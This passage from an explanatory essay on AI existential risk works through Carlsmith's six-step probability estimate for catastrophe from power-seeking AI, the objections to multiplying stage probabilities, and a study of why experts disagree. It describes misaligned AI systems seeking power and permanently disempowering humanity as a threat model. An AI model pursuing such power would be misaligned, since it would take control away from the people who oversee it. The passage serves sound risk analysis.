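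Klotz is right that good intentions do not guarantee foresight. A system could faithfully help its operators develop a technology whose effects neither it nor the operators understood. If the system warned them of the risks it could see, alignment would reduce this danger but not remove it. He concludes that people who want to build generally intelligent machines should have to show that the risks are manageable, though he does not call for a ban.

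### Does alignment have to come first?

MacAskill and Moorhouse object to leaving other problems for an aligned superintelligence to solve, because some will arrive before it does. An AI system could help design new weapons long before anyone had built a superintelligence. Some solutions also work only if people start early. Rival countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will build superintelligence first, but a country that already has it has much less reason to agree.

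They also expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, while people go on thinking and making decisions at the usual speed. If the Cuban missile crisis had happened ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a much riskier course. Aligned AI advisers could help in such a crisis, but people would still have to understand and trust the advice.

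Their objection defeats the claim that people should solve alignment first and leave the rest for later, but not the weaker claim that no other solution will last if a misaligned system later takes power. A treaty on biological weapons, for example, would do little good if people could no longer enforce it. But a permanent dictatorship would also take away most people's chance to solve any other problem, including alignment, so misalignment isn't unique in this respect.

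### Carlsmith's six steps

Dividing the misalignment route into steps helps in judging how probable it is. Carlsmith did this in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.

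He then estimated the probability of six claims about the period up to 2070. He estimated each one assuming that the earlier claims were true, so multiplying the six estimates gives the probability that all the claims are true.

| Claim | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
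| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the third claim, which is about alignment, a probability of only 40 per cent because training against visible power-seeking might be quite effective and ordinary tests should reveal many problems before release. But developers might still release a system they had doubts about if it were useful or profitable enough.

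The fourth claim is true only if people respond badly to earlier warnings, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The fifth is a much larger step than it may seem, because a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and humanity has survived worse. Carlsmith thought people might well get the problem under control even after damage on that scale.

Changing one or two of his numbers has a large effect:

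| Change | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Claim 1 rises to 95% | 7.5% |
| Claim 3 rises to 80% | 10.3% |
| Claims 1 and 3 both rise, as above | 15.0% |
| Claims 3 and 5 both rise to 80% | 20.6% |
| Claim 3 falls to 10% | 1.3% |

Someone impressed by AI progress since 2021 might raise the probability of the first claim to 95 per cent, but this change would add less than three percentage points to the overall estimate. Revising the probabilities of the claims about alignment and people's ability to respond could change it more. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all his estimates, the result ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

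The calculation can't show that misalignment is the most likely route to existential catastrophe, because it doesn't cover other routes. Carlsmith deliberately left out cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people, as well as misalignment that causes a catastrophe without power-seeking. A comparison would need equally careful estimates for each of these.

### Is it a mistake to multiply?

Carlsmith discusses several objections to estimates of this kind, including one that Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so the more steps an argument has, the less likely its conclusion will seem. Someone who habitually gives each step a probability of 80 per cent will arrive at 51 per cent for an argument with three steps, 26 per cent for one with six and 7 per cent for one with twelve, even if all three arguments describe the same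 events.

It is also hard to estimate a claim's probability on the assumption that the earlier claims are true. Suppose someone thinks about today's world and gives a trillion dollars of damage a 30 per cent chance. Her estimate should be higher for a world where companies have strong reasons to use powerful systems and safe ones are much harder to build. If she doesn't adjust it and uses 30 per cent in place of Carlsmith's 65, his result falls from 5.1 to 2.4 per cent.

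Finally, the conclusion can be true even if one of the steps is false. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong commercial incentive, or release one by accident. Carlsmith accepts that the product of his probabilities for the steps is therefore a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, and he would add a percentage point or two to it.

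He replies that a shorter argument can hide the same uncertainties. Someone who directly estimates the chance of catastrophe may forget how many things have to go wrong. To test his figure, he rewrote the argument in three steps, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. The test is weak because he knew the first answer and was trying to be consistent.

The objections are a good reason to distrust the exact figure, but the list of steps still helps people find where they disagree. If one person's estimate is 1 per cent and another's is 40, they can compare their answers claim by claim and may find that they differ mainly over how well people would respond to a disaster. Carlsmith also warns that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it, which may have affected his judgement in ways he can't correct.

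### Where do experts disagree?

Expert surveys give some evidence on the first of Carlsmith's claims. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would be able to outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought that, within five years of that point, technological progress was at least as likely as not to become over ten times faster. Rendall and colleagues add that the estimated arrival dates for such systems have quickly moved earlier since the survey. These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do and how soon, so they aren't evidence about whether it will be aligned.

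In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026 to find out why people disagree about the danger itself. They used language models to extract the guests' arguments about AI and divide them into premises. On existential risk, they found 106 pessimistic conclusions, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers, and 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other.

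The root disagreements in each of these pairs were those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. On average, about 40 per cent of them concerned what causes what, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent present facts and 11 per cent values.

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, with good AI systems helping to stop bad ones. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and thinks people would get no second chance after a failure. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a mistake, and several of Carlsmith's steps depend on the same questions.

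The pessimists mostly feared a loss of control. Twelve speakers argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for people. This shows that misalignment is prominent in the debate, but not that it is the most likely route to catastrophe. The guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and people may talk most about the newest danger. The language models seem to have recorded the arguments accurately, since two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 they checked.

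By these figures, only about 4 per cent of root disagreements are about definitions. If that is right, agreeing on what "intelligence" means would settle few of these disputes. But the method may undercount disagreements about definitions, because two speakers who use "intelligence" in different senses can appear to disagree about causes. For example, one may say that a more intelligent system would want to dominate people, and the other may deny it. Müller and Cannon's objection was about a difference of this kind, which they found only by closely reading a two-premise argument.
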